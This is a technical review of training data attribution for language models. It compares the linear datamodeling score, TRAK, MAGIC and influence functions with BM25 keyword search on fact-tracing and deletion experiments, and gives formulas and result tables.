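Park and colleagues proposed the LDS because existing ways of judging attribution methods had serious drawbacks. Measuring true leave-one-out effects or Shapley values takes too much computation at scale. Researchers can also test whether attribution scores help with another task, such as finding mislabelled examples, but the result may depend too much on the details of that task. The LDS gives a number, applies equally to images and text, and requires a method to make predictions that can be tested and found wrong.

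The LDS also lets researchers reuse retrained models, which take the most compute to produce. Random subsets don't depend on any method's rankings, so the same retrained models can test every method. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, computed the LDS for 28 configurations of attribution methods on GPT-2 using losses from 100 retrained models that were already public. By contrast, Li and colleagues needed 480 retrained models to compare two methods by targeted deletion on ten queries.

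### From TRAK to MAGIC

Park and colleagues used the score to test TRAK on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on BERT language models trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question. TRAK could match the score of datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computing time. Influence functions were about as fast as TRAK but predicted the retrained models' outputs much less well. SOURCE, a later method by Bae and colleagues, also approximately accounts for the training run.

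MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, differentiates through the run itself. It gives every training example a weight, normally 1, and works backwards through the optimizer's updates to calculate how a small change in that weight would alter the final loss on the query. For a set of weights w, the predicted loss is

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ (wᵢ − 1) × ∂f/∂wᵢ

where f(1) is the loss with all the data. Deleting example i sets wᵢ to 0 and so subtracts its derivative. The derivatives are exact for a single run with fixed starting parameters and a fixed order of data, which removes seed noise from the comparison. As with influence functions, though, only retraining can show whether the derivatives also predict a deletion.

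### Testing MAGIC while a model learns arithmetic

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, ran this check on small models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Their main model had 152 million parameters and trained on 3 billion tokens, half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic appeared as worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short pieces of code. Some training problems required multiplying a number and then adding to it, but none required adding before multiplying. The 200 test problems all used this order, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3 to get 156. Models trained without the arithmetic solved none of them. The main model solved all 200 a third of the way through training.

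Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints from this run and continued training from each for 100 steps, using 25,600 new blocks of 512 tokens. They used MAGIC to score every block for each of eight test queries. They then repeated each 100-step continuation 48 times, leaving out a different random 1% of the blocks each time, and measured the loss on the same queries. For each query, the LDS is the rank correlation between the 48 predicted changes in loss and the 48 measured ones. In the table, the typical change is the standard deviation of the measured changes.

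| Stage at the start of the window | Test problems solved | Loss on the queries | Typical change in loss | Change as share of loss | Median LDS | Range over queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 | 0.342 | 0.000266 | 0.08% | 0.99 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 | 0.101 | 0.000227 | 0.22% | 0.86 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 | 0.0067 | 0.0000767 | 1.1% | 0.99 | 0.983–0.996 |
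| Skill present | 174 of 200 | 0.00055 | 0.0000061 | 1.1% | 0.99 | 0.985–0.994 |

These predictions are very accurate, and comparing them with a simpler method shows why checking is useful. Lee and colleagues also scored the blocks by multiplying their gradients at the starting checkpoint by the query's gradient. The ranking looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, so a researcher who judged it by its plausibility would probably have accepted it. Yet its LDS was only 0.21 and 0.13 in the two windows of the larger models where they tried it.

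The effects that MAGIC predicted were very small. A typical removal changed the loss by at most about 1%, and even training on all the data changed the number of test problems solved by only a few over a window. The results therefore show which blocks slightly speed up or slow down the fall in loss, and most of the improvement in accuracy came later. All four windows also branch from one training run. An LDS of 0.99 here isn't comparable with the same score from random halves of a whole corpus, where the changes in the data are much larger and each model may start from a new seed.

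The method also failed over longer stretches of training. On a model with 86 million parameters, the derivatives grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step that MAGIC worked backwards. After 30,518 steps, 44.7% of the scores were undefined or too large for the computer to represent. Clipping the derivatives kept the scores finite, but the LDS was then 0.22 at one seed and 0.17 at another. Each value came from 12 subsets, too few to distinguish it from chance. The method failed even on fairly short windows. With 256 blocks per step, the LDS fell from between 0.57 and 0.94 at 100 steps to 0.28 at 200 and −0.08 at 400. The limit depends on batch size as well as the number of steps.

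The rankings of individual blocks did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size, optimizer or damping (a setting that stabilises the optimizer's updates) but kept the blocks the same, the rank correlations between the scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Changing the seed gave correlations between 0.00 and 0.08. A developer deciding what to filter from a future model's data needs a ranking that holds for that model's training run. The broader pattern was more stable. Worked examples and isolated facts consistently had the largest effects in both directions.

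Lee and colleagues also deleted whole formats. Starting from the checkpoint where the skill was appearing, for each deletion they removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks and trained on the rest for eight epochs with three seeds. Models that lost random blocks solved 148 of the 200 test problems on average. Those that lost the isolated facts solved 126, those that lost the code 139, and those that lost the verbal descriptions about 144. None of the models that lost the worked examples solved any problems, even though the checkpoint they started from had solved 17.

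Adding up the MAGIC scores would not have predicted this. Worked examples were 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, but they were also 2.4 times as common among the most harmful 5%. Their average score was close to zero, so the sum would predict only a small effect from deleting them all. The deletion went far beyond the conditions of the LDS test, since it removed an entire format over eight epochs instead of a random 1% over 100 steps. The result may exaggerate how much of the models' arithmetic ability came from the worked examples, because they were the only format that matched the arithmetic test. In a separate evaluation, models that solved up to 99% of problems in familiar notation solved at most 2% of the same problems in plain English, so the deletion may have removed familiarity with the test format more than the ability to do arithmetic.

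### When a fact has ten sources

Suppose ten documents state a fact, and any one of them is enough for a model to learn it. A random half of a large corpus leaves out each document with probability 1/2, so it leaves out all ten with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The chance that at least one of 100 random halves lacks the fact is 1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰, or about 9%. It rises to about 39% with 500 halves, and reaching 95% would take about 3,070. So in a typical LDS experiment, every retrained model will probably be able to reproduce the fact.

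The measured outputs would still vary, because a model trained on seven statements of the fact may assign it a higher probability than a model trained on three. An attribution method can get a high LDS by predicting these differences. Suppose a method gives equal scores to nine of the ten statements and misses the tenth because of its unusual wording. If the loss depends only on how many of the ten statements a subset contains, the method's predictions correlate with that number at √(9/10), or about 0.95, and its LDS will be similar. But if a developer deletes the nine documents the method found and retrains, the new model still learns the fact from the tenth.

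Smaller subsets would produce more models trained without any of the ten documents. If each subset keeps only 10% of the corpus, about 35% of the subsets will contain none of them. However, a model trained on a tenth of the data may fail to learn much of what the original model learned, so its failure is weaker evidence of what the original depends on. Removing only 1% at a time, as Lee and colleagues did, makes it even less likely that every source is removed. Even if a fact had only two sources, a random removal would take out both only about once in 10,000 attempts.

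### What fixed scores cannot express

The LDS adds up scores because that is how most attribution methods treat groups of documents. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) prove that if a method computes its scores once and adds up those same scores for every subset, adding a document changes the prediction by the same amount whatever else the subset contains. Fixed scores therefore cannot show that a document matters only when another is missing, or only when another is present.

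Very different situations can produce identical scores. The table gives a model's result on a query under three rules for how documents A and B contribute to it.

| Documents kept | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each supplies half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Documents A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.5 in three different cases. In the first, either document is enough, as in the earlier example of a fact in two documents. In the second, both are needed, so A contributes 0 when it is added first and 1 when it is added second. In the third, each supplies half of the result, so A always contributes 0.5. Deleting A from the full corpus lowers the result by 0 in the first case, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third, so a developer cannot predict the effect of the deletion from the Shapley values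 alone.

Following Heidari and colleagues, let g(t) be the average effect of adding a document when every other document is present with probability t. For A, g(t) is 1 − t if either document is enough, t if both are needed, and always 0.5 if each supplies half. The three lines are furthest apart at t = 0 and t = 1, and t = 1 corresponds to deleting only A from the full corpus. They cross at t = 0.5, which corresponds to random halves of the corpus. An experiment on random halves therefore estimates an average effect that is the same in all three cases, so the estimate does not distinguish them.

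More retraining cannot remove this limit. Suppose a fact has k sources, each sufficient by itself, and every random subset includes each document with probability 1/2. The best linear datamodel gives each source a coefficient of (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹. Together, these coefficients explain a variance of k(1/2)²ᵏ out of a total of (1/2)ᵏ(1 − (1/2)ᵏ), where a model that knows the fact counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. The share explained is

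k / (2ᵏ − 1)

This is 67% for two sources, 43% for three and only 1% for ten, even with an unlimited number of retrained models.

Heidari and colleagues tested how much this matters with small transformers trained to carry out three additions in a row. They divided the removable data into 24 groups. Each test sequence depended on two relations, each taught only by three interchangeable groups. They trained models on random selections of groups, then fitted several kinds of datamodel to the results. Some included terms for combinations of up to three groups. Their method used tensor networks, which represent combinations of many groups with relatively few coefficients. The table shows results after fitting to 1,024 retrained models. Deletion errors are measured on the natural log of the probability of the right answer.

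| Datamodel | Variance left unexplained on new random selections | Typical error after deleting all three sources of a relation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67% | 2.74 |
| All combinations of up to three groups | 34% | 3.87 |
| Selected combinations of up to three groups | 27% | 6.29 |
| Tensor train (a type of tensor network) | 7% | 1.40 |

Doubling the number of retrained models from 512 to 1,024 reduced the linear datamodel's unexplained variance only from 69% to 67%. Accuracy on random selections did not guarantee accuracy on targeted deletions. On random selections, the datamodel with selected combinations left less than half as much variance unexplained as the linear one, but its error on the deletions was more than twice as large. This is probably because random selections contained about 12 groups, whereas the targeted deletions left 21, so the datamodels had to extrapolate far beyond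 the data used to fit them. Even the tensor train's error of 1.40 means its predicted probabilities were typically off by a factor of about four.

This task was designed to contain strong interactions, and additive scores do better on more ordinary data. When Heidari and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on different selections of facts about sport and music, a linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance in the results and a single tensor-network model explained 67%. On a news-classification task, the typical relative error in the estimated Shapley values was 0.36 for the linear datamodel and 0.33 for the tensor train. The error from adding up scores depends on how often documents in the corpus duplicate or complete one another.

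### Random subsets and targeted deletion on GPT-2

Heo and colleagues ran both kinds of test on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Their method, EOGP, compresses each training example's gradient, then stores only the sign of each remaining number and a scale for each part of the network. For the LDS, they used the 100 public sets of losses, each from a model fine-tuned on a random half of the data.

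The deletion test added up each training passage's scores over 50 validation passages and removed the 50 to 300 passages with the highest totals. It then fine-tuned GPT-2 again with five seeds and measured the rise in perplexity on the same 50 validation passages. The controls included models fine-tuned on all the data and models fine-tuned without randomly chosen passages.

The two tests largely ranked the compression methods the same way. EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 kilobytes per example than any competing compression method with 1,536 kilobytes. Removing the passages EOGP ranked highest also raised perplexity more than removing those its competitors ranked highest. This is good evidence that a higher LDS can indicate that a method finds more influential text, at least for this model and dataset.

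This result is weaker evidence that the method can find every source of a particular fact. Many training passages probably make small contributions to how well a model predicts Wikipedia prose, so adding up their scores may be a reasonable approximation. A rise in average perplexity doesn't show that the model has lost any specific knowledge. The result also applies only to fine-tuning, since every run started from the same pretrained GPT-2.

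Retraining OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, even for the LDS, so Heo and colleagues measured how closely each compressed method reproduced the rankings from uncompressed EK-FAC influence functions. They justified this with their GPT-2 results, where agreement with EK-FAC's top 20 examples had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the LDS across the 28 configurations. The results for the larger models therefore depend on the assumptions that EK-FAC predicts retraining as well for them as it does for GPT-2, and that a method that does well on random subsets will also do well on the deletions a developer would want to make.

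## Does keyword search find a fact's sources as well as influence methods?

Keyword search usually beats influence methods at finding the documents that state a fact, even though it uses no information about the model. But when researchers train the model for one more step on the documents each method found, those from the influence method raise the probability of the answer more. Keyword search depends on the sources sharing words with the query, as they do in most benchmarks for this task.

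### Scoring documents by shared words

BM25 gives a document points for every query word it contains, and rare words earn more points. The score of document d for query q is

BM25(d, q) = Σ w(t) × (k₁ + 1) × f / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A) + f), over all words t in q

w(t) = log((N + 1) / n)

Here f is the number of times the word t appears in d, L is the length of d in words, and A is the average document length in words. N is the number of documents in the corpus, and n is the number that contain t. The settings k₁ and b control how quickly repeated uses of a word stop adding to the score and how strongly the formula penalises long documents, respectively. Yu and colleagues set k₁ to 1.5 and b to 0.75. The version in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) adds w(t) once more for each query word. This raises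 every document's score equally, so the ranking stays the same.

Suppose the query is "Marie Curie was born in", with the answer "Warsaw", and the corpus has a million documents with an average length of ten words. One document reads "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and later lived abroad". Another reads "Chopin was born near Warsaw and studied music in Warsaw". Both are of average length, so a word that appears once scores exactly its weight, and a word that appears twice scores 5/3.5, or 1.43, times its weight.

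| Query word | Documents containing it | Weight | Curie document | Chopin document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0 |
| Curie | 100 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 0 |
| was | 500,000 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| born | 100,000 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| in | 800,000 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Warsaw | 1,000 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 9.87 |
| Total | | | 26.24 | 13.08 |

The Curie document scores highest because it contains her name, which accounts for 16 of its 26 points. A document that reads "Polonium's discoverer, a native of the Polish capital, studied physics" would score zero, even though it also gives Curie's birthplace.

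### The FTRACE benchmark

Akyürek and colleagues built FTRACE to measure how well attribution methods trace facts. Its main part, FTRACE-TREx, has a corpus of 1.56 million training examples, each a sentence from a Wikipedia abstract with one entity masked. The 31,479 queries are template sentences that express facts from the same database, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___", where the answer is the BBC. Each query has 83 annotated proponents on average. This counts each masking of a sentence separately, though a method only has to find the right sentence.

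They fine-tuned mT5-base, a 580-million-parameter model, on this corpus. They then tested the methods on facts that the model had apparently learned in fine-tuning, because the right answer was not among its top three guesses before fine-tuning but ranked first afterwards. If the model had already known a fact, the fact's true sources would be in the pretraining data, where no method could find them.

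The benchmark measures retrieval in two ways. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average, over all queries, of 1 divided by the rank of the first annotated proponent. If the first proponents for three queries are at ranks 1, 2 and 10, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. Recall at 10 is the share of a fact's proponents that appear in the top ten results.

Gradient scores took too long to compute for the whole corpus, so each method ranked a small set of candidates for each query. The set contained all the annotated proponents, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 other random examples.

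| Method | MRR | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.609 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 0.486 | 0.560 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 0.624 | 0.575 |
| Embeddings from the fine-tuned model | 0.643 | 0.579 |
| TracIn plus embeddings, pretrained model | 0.677 | 0.616 |
| Any example with the right answer | 0.145 | 0.103 |

BM25 clearly leads in MRR. The methods are much closer in recall, where adding TracIn's scores to the embedding scores does about as well as BM25.

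Parts of the set-up favoured the neural methods. Akyürek and colleagues tried many combinations of layers, checkpoints and settings for these methods and reported the best, but ran BM25 with its default settings. The small candidate set also left out most of the corpus's wrong answers, which made the task easier for the neural methods but not for BM25, because BM25's own top 100 results were always included. A method that loses to BM25 under these conditions would also lose on the full corpus.

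BM25 had advantages too. The queries and their proponents come from the same database of facts, so they usually name the same two entities. The labels also favor methods that match those names. For the query about Husain, T-REx counts as a proponent a sentence saying that she took over as word pronouncer on a BBC spelling programme, while one of TracIn's top results concerned a physicist named Tasneem Zehra Husain. mT5 had also already been pretrained on all of Wikipedia, so it may have partly learned many of the "new" facts. In that case, the fine-tuning examples would produce small gradients, a problem called saturation.

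FTRACE-Synth, the benchmark's other part, removes most of these advantages. It uses 5,000 invented entities, each with four names, so "entity-3300" in a query may appear as "MMMCCC-entity" in the corpus. It also gives each relation two wordings. The pretrained model answered none of these queries correctly, and the fine-tuned model answered 81% correctly. TracIn's MRR was now 1.00, compared with 0.996 for embeddings and 0.877 for BM25. Of TracIn's top ten results, 99.5% stated the fact, compared with 52.0% of BM25's. The candidate set again makes the neural scores upper bounds. Because FTRACE-Synth removes prior knowledge and shared wording together, it is unclear which of them had lowered the gradient methods' scores.

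### Searching a whole pretraining corpus

Chang and colleagues made the search much harder. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a text-embedding model, on 5,415 facts. For each fact, they had each method rank all 19.6 million T-REx sentences, then all 365 million C4 passages on which their 8-billion-parameter model had trained. C4 has no fact labels, so another language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. In a manual check, this judge had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%. Recall at 10 here means the share of queries with at least one correct document in the top ten.

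| Method | T-REx: MRR | T-REx: recall at 10 | T-REx: tail-patch | C4: MRR | C4: recall at 10 | C4: tail-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11% |

Both text searches find documents that state the fact far more often than TrackStar does. For about half the facts, TrackStar still ranks a passage stating the fact in the top ten out of 365 million. But on the tail-patch test, where the model takes one extra training step on a retrieved document, TrackStar's documents raise the answer's probability more than twice as much as BM25's.

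The experiment also suggests that small candidate sets can be very misleading. TRAK's MRR was 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it a small set like FTRACE's, but only 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute this largely to the output function whose gradients TRAK uses and to the fact that TRAK doesn't scale gradients to equal length. For a plain gradient product, this scaling alone raised the MRR from 0.064 to 0.266.

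### Why the two tests disagree

On T-REx, even the annotated proponents raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose, so BM25's lower tail-patch score doesn't come from choosing the wrong sentences.

Many of the documents TrackStar retrieves make the right answer easier to guess without stating the fact. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, TrackStar's top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a different man named Alemayehu. A model that has learned little about Shumye could still predict an Ethiopian city from his name. In the C4 results, 62% of TrackStar's top documents contained at least part of the answer.

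Some documents supply one step of an inference. When a prompt asked for a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. The passage counts as a miss under the benchmark's rules, though his birthplace is a good reason to answer "Dutch".

Saturation probably also contributes, because a model may learn common facts early in training. The share of TrackStar's results that stated the fact fell for facts that appear more than 10,000 times in C4, even though more documents stated these facts. Chang and colleagues think saturation may explain part of this drop, along with badly formed queries such as "City is located in the following country".

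Other results are errors. For the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, TrackStar's top passage advertised a podcast about comics. Long, repetitive passages also ranked too high, possibly because many weak similarities add up over a whole document.

Each test also favours the method that most resembles it. Documents that state a fact usually contain its names, which BM25 matches directly. The tail-patch test takes a small training step on a document, which changes the query's loss by roughly the step size times a product of the document's and the query's gradients. TrackStar ranks documents by a similar product, so its lead on this test is partly evidence that its approximations work.

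The gap between documents that state a fact and documents that influence the model's prediction of it seems to narrow as models improve. TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and amount of training, so larger and better-trained models apparently depend more on text that states the fact.

### When the sources use different words

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *FASTTRACK*, tested BM25 on FTRACE-TREx after rewriting the queries with an automatic paraphraser. Precision (the share of retrieved documents that are correct) and recall both fell "by a wide margin". Only the wording of the queries had changed, so BM25's performance depends heavily on that wording.

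A method that uses a language model to read the text can find a fact's sources much better than BM25. FASTTRACK groups the corpus into clusters of similar documents and has a language model give each cluster keywords. For each query, it finds clusters with similar keywords, then asks a GPT model which of their documents support the fact. On 100 queries and a corpus of 10,000 examples, FASTTRACK had an F1 score of 0.72, where F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. BM25 scored 0.40, TracIn 0.02 and embeddings 0.01.

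BM25 can also rank documents that contradict the query highly, because they tend to use the same words. Chen and colleagues used as a query the claim that the Alloy Digital network reaches more than 100 million people a month. BM25's second result gave the figure as over 95 million. On VitaminC, a collection of claims with Wikipedia passages that support or refute them, BM25 had an F1 score of 0.55, compared with 0.91 for FASTTRACK.

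This doesn't show that gradient methods are the better alternative. TracIn did far worse than BM25 on the original wording, and Chen and colleagues found that TracIn often retrieved sentences that merely shared the query's masked word.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a better case for gradient methods. This benchmark covers fact tracing, choosing training data and filtering out toxic text. For fact tracing, Jiao and colleagues partly rewrote the data so that documents and queries shared fewer words. Yu and colleagues cite DATE-LM as a benchmark where BM25 trails gradient methods, in contrast to the results on FTRACE and C4. However, Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best on all their tasks, and in some applications simple methods that don't use attribution matched or beat attribution methods.

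### A benchmark with invented facts and decoys

These benchmarks use different corpora, models and queries, so comparing them can't show which difference reversed the ranking. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark to change one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on facts they invented, so that no pretraining document could be a source.

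One task teaches invented functions that always return the same value. A language model wrote documents about each function in seven styles, such as tutorials and test files. A document might explain that f7 returns v7 for every input. Both names are new tokens added to the trained model's vocabulary. The query is "The output of f7(67) is", and neither this phrasing nor the input 67 appears in the documents. Another task teaches rules for sorting objects. For instance, suitcases with a red strap go to the Birch queue and the rest go to Cedar, whatever their other properties. The query asks about a "valise", a word that doesn't appear in the training documents.

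The main experiments used 50 facts, and the number of documents per fact ranged from 1 to 50. One version of the function task added a decoy for every real document. A decoy copies the query's wording and ends with the right answer but names another function, as in "The output of g7(12) is v7". Each method is scored by the share of a fact's N documents that it places in its top N. A random ranking would score about 0.02, or 0.01 with decoys.

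BM25's recall averaged 1.00 on functions, 0.96 on functions with decoys and 1.00 on sorting rules. Its worst result was 0.89, with decoys and 50 documents per fact. Standard gradient scores did much worse. EK-FAC influence functions averaged 0.59 on functions, 0.06 with decoys and 0.19 on sorting rules. TRAK's recall on functions fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50, and decoys reduced it to almost zero for every number of documents per fact.

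Redundancy may not be the only cause of TRAK's decline, because the model also saw each document fewer times as the number of documents per fact grew. Yu and colleagues trained for about 1,000 steps in each case, so the model saw each document 200 times when each fact had one document but only four times when each fact had 50.

The decoys are also a fairly easy test for BM25 because they lack the function's name, which is the rarest word in the query. They share only the query's common words and its answer. A harder decoy would mention f7 many times without saying what it returns.

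BM25 was also far faster. It ranked 500 documents in about five seconds on an ordinary processor, while computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores took nearly three hours on an Nvidia A100.

### Why the gradient scores fail

Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two standard choices in how methods calculate a document's gradient. They found this by splitting each document's score into contributions from its individual tokens.

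The usual score averages over every token. Documents in the function task are about 240 tokens long, and only a few of those tokens connect the function to its value. If five tokens each contribute 1, together they add only 5/240, or 0.02, to the document's score, and small random contributions from the other 235 tokens can easily outweigh that. Averaging also favours the decoys, which are only about 12 tokens long. One strongly matching token that contributes 1 would add 1/12, or 0.08, to a decoy's score, four times as much as the five tokens add to the real document's.

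The other problem comes from the training loss, −log p for each token, which is also called cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). If p′ is the rate at which p changes with some parameter, the gradients for that parameter are

cross-entropy: −p′ / p

negative log-odds: −p′ / (p × (1 − p))

The cross-entropy gradient is therefore 1 − p times the log-odds gradient. This factor halves the gradient when p is 0.5 and divides it by 100 when p is 0.99. A model that has learned that f7 returns v7 assigns a probability near 1 to "v7" in a training document, so the token that states the fact contributes almost nothing to the document's score. Less predictable words around it, such as those in an introduction, contribute much more.

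TRAK already uses log-odds, but it then multiplies each document's score by 1 minus the average probability of its tokens. This factor was between 0.007 and 0.009 for the real documents, which the model had memorised, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the decoys. The decoys therefore had at least 19 times the weight of the real documents.

### How much the correction repairs

The correction uses log-odds gradients for the training documents and averages only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each one. The two changes work best together. With decoys and 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient product had a recall of 0.01 under the standard method. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, using log-odds gradients alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

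The table gives average recall before and after both changes. TracIn appears in a compressed form that allows scores for individual tokens.

| Method | Functions | Functions with decoys | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| Gradient product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| TracIn | 0.14 → 1.00 | 0.04 → 0.99 | 0.06 → 0.32 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
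| BM25, for comparison | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

On functions, several gradient methods match BM25 after the correction, and with decoys three of them do slightly better. TrackStar still does poorly with decoys. Yu and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that this is because scaling its gradients to equal length gives short documents extra weight. They also ran TrackStar without its query-type adjustment, which Chang and colleagues had found helpful.

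When the corpus included decoys, much of the failure came from dividing by document length. With log-odds gradients, EK-FAC's recall was 0.18 when it averaged over all tokens and 0.99 when it summed over them. Summing would suit a corpus with short decoys, but it could favour long, repetitive documents like those TrackStar wrongly retrieved from C4.

Sorting rules are much harder to trace. Even after the correction, EK-FAC finds only 55% of the sources on average, falling from 87% with five documents per rule to 41% with 50. The log-odds gradients focus on more relevant tokens. One document rose from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12 because the highest-scoring tokens changed from the names of objects to the names of the queues. But every rule uses the same two queue names, so a high score on those tokens does little to distinguish one rule from another.

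The correction may help less with pretraining data. These models saw a small set of documents many times, so their gradients vanished more than they would after one or two passes through a huge corpus. In the T-REx search by Chang and colleagues, the average token probability in a sentence was never above about 0.4, and TRAK's weighting by 1 minus that average had little effect. Individual tokens in those sentences could still have probabilities near 1, so changing the loss token by token might help even there. Choosing how many tokens to keep is also harder with a real corpus, because researchers have no list of correct sources to check the choice against.

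For retrieval alone, keyword search is a strong baseline when a fact's sources share distinctive words with the query, as they mostly do in these benchmarks. FTRACE's queries and sentences usually name the same entities. In the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, every document about a function contains its unique name, and the documents for a sorting rule use the same words for an object's properties as the query does. Yu and colleagues call for datasets where this overlap is no longer a reliable shortcut. Until more such datasets exist, researchers can infer little from BM25's near-perfect recall about how many sources it would miss in a corpus where writers describe the same fact in different words.

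## Does a model lose a fact when its attributed documents are removed?

When researchers delete every document labelled as stating a fact and retrain the model, it usually still gets the fact right. Deleting the documents ranked highest by influence methods can lower accuracy much more, although most of those documents aren't labelled as stating the fact. These deletions also make the model worse at other facts of the same kind, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a method has found the sources of one particular fact.

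### TRAK's deletion test

In 2023, Park and colleagues ran a deletion test because TRAK had done poorly at fact tracing. Its mean reciprocal rank on FTRACE-TREx was 0.42, above TracIn's 0.09 but below BM25's 0.77. They wanted to know whether TRAK had failed or the benchmark was measuring the wrong thing.

Park and colleagues used mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, and 50 facts that it had learned in fine-tuning. They made three reduced versions of the fine-tuning data by removing the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, BM25's top 500 for each fact, or the annotated proponents. Some examples were listed for several facts, so they removed 17,914 examples for TRAK, 18,146 for BM25 and 10,780 for the annotated proponents, out of about 1.56 million. They then fine-tuned new models on each version and averaged the results over eight of them.

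Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 34 percentage points after retraining without the examples TRAK selected, 10 points without BM25's selections, and 12 points without the annotated proponents. Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK can find the examples that teach a model a fact even when it misses the sentences that state the fact. On this view, TRAK's low retrieval score was an artifact of the benchmark.

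The experiment had no retrained controls. Park and colleagues measured every drop from the original model's 100% accuracy on these facts, so the drops include any accuracy lost by retraining with new seeds. This loss was probably no more than about 10 points, since the models trained without BM25's examples still answered 90% of the facts, and models trained on all the data should do at least as well. But it could account for most of the 10- and 12-point drops. TRAK's 24-point lead over BM25 doesn't depend on the baseline, because Park and colleagues removed a similar number of examples for each method and measured both drops from the same 100%.

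### The same test with controls

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with the same model and corpus. Fine-tuning for 60,000 steps raised mT5-small's accuracy on the benchmark's queries from 10.7% to 33.7%, and the model gained 8,437 facts it had previously got wrong. They drew 50 facts at random from those the model already answered correctly at the halfway point, which excluded facts it only happened to get right at the end.

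They also removed the same number of examples for every method, testing totals of 2,000, 5,000 and 11,522. The largest total equals the number of annotated proponents and is 0.7% of the corpus. To reach each total, they cycled through the 50 facts, deleting the next-ranked example for each and skipping any they had already deleted. Deleting the top 500 examples for each fact, as Park and colleagues did, would have removed between 4,800 and 18,200 examples, depending on how much the lists overlapped.

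For each set of documents chosen by an influence method, they fine-tuned eight new models without those documents. They also trained eight controls with nothing removed, using the same seeds. The controls answered between 80% and 92% of the 50 facts, averaging 86%. Measuring each drop from 100% would therefore have added 14 points of ordinary variation between runs.

The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points, plus or minus one standard error. The last two columns are for the largest budget. "Log-odds" marks the corrected gradients described in the previous section.

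| Examples chosen by | 2,000 deleted | 5,000 deleted | 11,522 deleted | Annotated proponents deleted | Drop on other facts in the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 9 ± 3 | 10 ± 2 | 8 ± 2 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 ± 3 | 28 ± 2 | 40 ± 4 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 13 ± 1 | 25 ± 2 | 30 ± 2 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 18 ± 2 | 28 ± 2 | 44 ± 2 | 27% | 15.3 |
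| EK-FAC, log-odds, top ten tokens | 20 ± 3 | 32 ± 3 | 46 ± 3 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Gradient product, as published | 3 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 | 7 ± 3 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Gradient product, log-odds | 8 ± 2 | 22 ± 2 | 22 ± 3 | 17% | 8.4 |
| BM25 | 3 ± 1 | 5 ± 1 | 15 ± 5 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Annotation | 4 (one seed) | 4 ± 4 | 9 ± 3 | 100% | 1.1 |

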